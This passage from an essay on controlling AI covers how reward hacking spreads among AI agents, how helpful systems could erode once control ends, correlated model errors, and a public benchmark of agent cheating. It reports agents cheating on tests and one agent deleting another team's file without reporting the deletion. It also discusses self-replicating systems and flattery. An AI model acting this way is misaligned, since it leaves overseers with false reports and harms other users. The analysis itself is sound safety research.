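This kind of recovery also requires that the behaviour people want is the behaviour that succeeds in the world. This holds in the model because the right behaviour is by definition the one that leaves the most successors. But a market in which customers enjoy flattery would not correct an evaluator that favoured it.

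Bad work can spread as an example even when an evaluator correctly rejects it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated.

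Even after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. In experiments that changed only the label, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected. The cheating also carried over to new problems. A controller whose agents share their work should therefore remove rejected cheats from the shared record as well as mark them as failures.

### When control ends

Even good control can have only a temporary effect. Control may end if a developer publishes a model's weights, a legal restriction expires, or AI systems begin to replicate without human permission. Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution gives an idea of how quickly good behaviour could then erode.

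In their earlier example, helping humans reduces a system's growth by 5 per cent per generation, and humans favour neither kind of system. After 50 generations, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, of its former level. The share of helpful systems can remain high for much longer. If control had made 99 per cent of systems helpful, 88 per cent would still be helpful after 50 generations, 37 per cent after 100 and 4 per cent after 150.

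More thorough control delays the decline. Helpful systems keep their majority for about 90 generations if they start at 99 per cent, compared with 43 if they start at 90 per cent. If the controller removed every self-directed system, the decline could not begin until one reappeared, for instance through retraining.

Humans can prevent most of the loss by continuing to favour helpful systems, for example by repairing them first after a shared failure. The share of helpful systems shrinks in every generation between the end of control and the start of this support, so if humans wait, those systems have to recover from a smaller share.

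### One update for everyone

Suppose every AI model has a 1 per cent chance each year of developing a severe fault. If ten models serve equal numbers of people and their faults are independent, the average number of people affected is the same as if everyone used one model. The chance that at least one model develops a fault rises to almost 10 per cent, but the chance that all ten do is negligible. People can then switch to a model without the fault, and the difference between models makes the fault easier to notice.

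Today's models seem much less independent than this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

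Forecasts follow the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs may be responsible.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. Buying from several developers may therefore protect a customer less as models improve. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. A backup helps when one provider's service goes down, but less when both models would make the same mistake.

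Copies of one model add even less variety. Ten agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, according to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026). Together they were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2 per cent.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates a similar effect in dollars. A single AI agent would need $2,245 in capital to cover rare losses. In a group of 256 independent agents, the requirement drops to $153 each, because few would fail at once. If all 256 share a base model, the requirement is $782 each. These figures come from a risk model, not from observed losses.

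The baseline for comparison partly determines how alarming such correlations are. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues that any measurement of excess agreement depends on the chosen baseline for independence and on which models and questions researchers include. For their figure of 33 per cent, Kim and colleagues assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of exam questions, so part of the agreement may reflect the questions. The cause matters less to someone relying on a backup model, because the backup fails either way.

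A central developer can create some variety on purpose, for example by leaving a random 1 per cent of users on the previous version for several months. Comparing two versions over the same weeks would have helped Anthropic's researchers tell whether the rise in troubling Claude conversations came from the model or its users, because both groups would have changed in the same way.

A developer could also release each change to a small group first, although this would delay good corrections. A one-week delay lets an unwanted variant's odds grow by 4 per cent if its selection advantage is 0.04 per week, and by 35 per cent if it is 0.3. The delay therefore does little harm when a trait spreads slowly. But the trial has to measure more than approval, or another flattering update would pass.

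### The same control, very different models

If central control reliably produced good behaviour, models that their developers fully control would behave similarly well. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

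| Model | Weights | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Closed | 62.8% |

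The individual figures are imprecise (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent), but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large for chance to explain. Both of those models are closed, so the developer's ability to change every copy does not determine how a model behaves. What the developer trains and tests for seems to matter more. CyberScoop reported in July 2026 that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had found no link between a model's ability and its tendency to cheat. They thought training and alignment techniques were responsible.

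The table also has evidence for central control. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't prove that either company was correcting a known fault, but they show that one company's products can improve a lot.

Such improvement might be less likely without rivals. If Google had been the only developer, a cheating rate of 62.8 per cent could have looked normal. Developers also rank differently on different faults. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. If one company supplied every model, all users would be exposed to that company's particular weaknesses.

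If customers chose models by these results, developers would have a reason to train for the test, which could make it another wrong target. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to make such training harder. It sells private evaluations to developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself.

### Who selects the selectors?

A company depends on investors, customers and governments to survive, and they can reward traits in developers that lead to bad choices about AI, such as a willingness to release models before testing them properly. Subscribers' complaints led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o after withdrawing it.

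In Lo and Zhao's model, judging which AI systems deserve support takes effort, but everyone shares the benefits of better AI. Selection therefore eliminates careful evaluators unless they also gain something privately. A developer that spends an extra month on testing is at a similar disadvantage if its rivals release sooner and customers can't tell which model is better. Public test results can help the careful developer, because customers can then choose the better model.

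Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI could gradually reduce human influence over the economy, the state and culture. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, money and cooperation. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and competition could push companies and states to adopt AI even if many people disliked the result. Centralising control over AI would then give more power to institutions that were serving human interests less. Elections or laws could counteract these incentives.

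Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, considers culture the most dangerous of these because people may not notice the loss. If AI systems change what people want, they will experience the new preferences as their own. Their ratings would then show approval, so a developer that relies on those ratings would get no warning. Sahoo also argues that controlling AI according to one dominant set of values would make society more fragile.

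Sahoo's remedy is citizens' assemblies with binding authority over how companies deploy AI in cultural life. They would work in 18-month cycles, too slowly to respond to a fault that spreads in weeks. Sahoo would therefore require companies to get approval before deploying new kinds of cultural AI, which would prevent some mistakes but would also delay useful products.

Controllers also need people who can judge AI without relying on it. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao assume that this independence puts people at a disadvantage in ordinary times but protects them when AI fails. The share of people that selection keeps independent then equals the probability of an AI failure per human generation divided by the size of the disadvantage, up to a maximum of 1. If the disadvantage is 30 per cent and the probability of failure is 3 per cent, only a tenth of people stay independent.

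In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, at least 40 per cent of people must be independent for their penalties to favour compliant AI, even with perfect inspection. If the cost is 30 per cent, reaching that share requires the probability of AI failure to be above 12 per cent. More reliable AI could therefore leave humans less able to control it. Selection among people takes generations, but a company could lose the same ability within a few years by replacing its human testers with AI.

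Those replacements would share some of the faults they were meant to find. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. A grader accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. In the penalty model, these mistakes raise the inspectors' error rate.

### Reversing mistakes and preventing abuse

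Defenders of central control can reply that its mistakes are at least reversible. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, whereas nobody can recall a faulty open model. This is a real advantage when someone notices the fault and a good earlier version exists, but restoring that version does not undo what users did on bad advice. If a rival had distilled the faulty version before it was withdrawn, the rival's model could also keep the trait.

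Deliberate abuse is harder to reverse, because whoever could reverse it may benefit from it. A developer could make its model favour a political party or recommend the developer's products, and a government could secretly order a similar change. Users who see only their own conversations might never notice the pattern.

Two earlier cases come close to this, but neither proves abuse. Grok 4 tended to look up the views of Musk or xAI when people asked for its own. The US government cited a security concern for its directive on Fable 5, but a government with worse motives could use the same power.

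Outside checks can make abuse easier to detect. Reporters could see how xAI had edited Grok's instructions because the company published them. A law could require developers to record such changes and give independent testers access to the version the public uses. Published instructions would not reveal a bias from training, so testers would also need to compare the model's answers over time.

Open weights are a stronger safeguard because people who distrust a developer can keep using a version it cannot alter. But they can also keep using a harmful version after the developer has corrected it. Detecting abuse requires far fewer copies outside the developer's control than escaping it does. A few universities or public laboratories could keep old versions of both open and closed models on secure machines and test them against new ones, while most users still received the developer's corrections.
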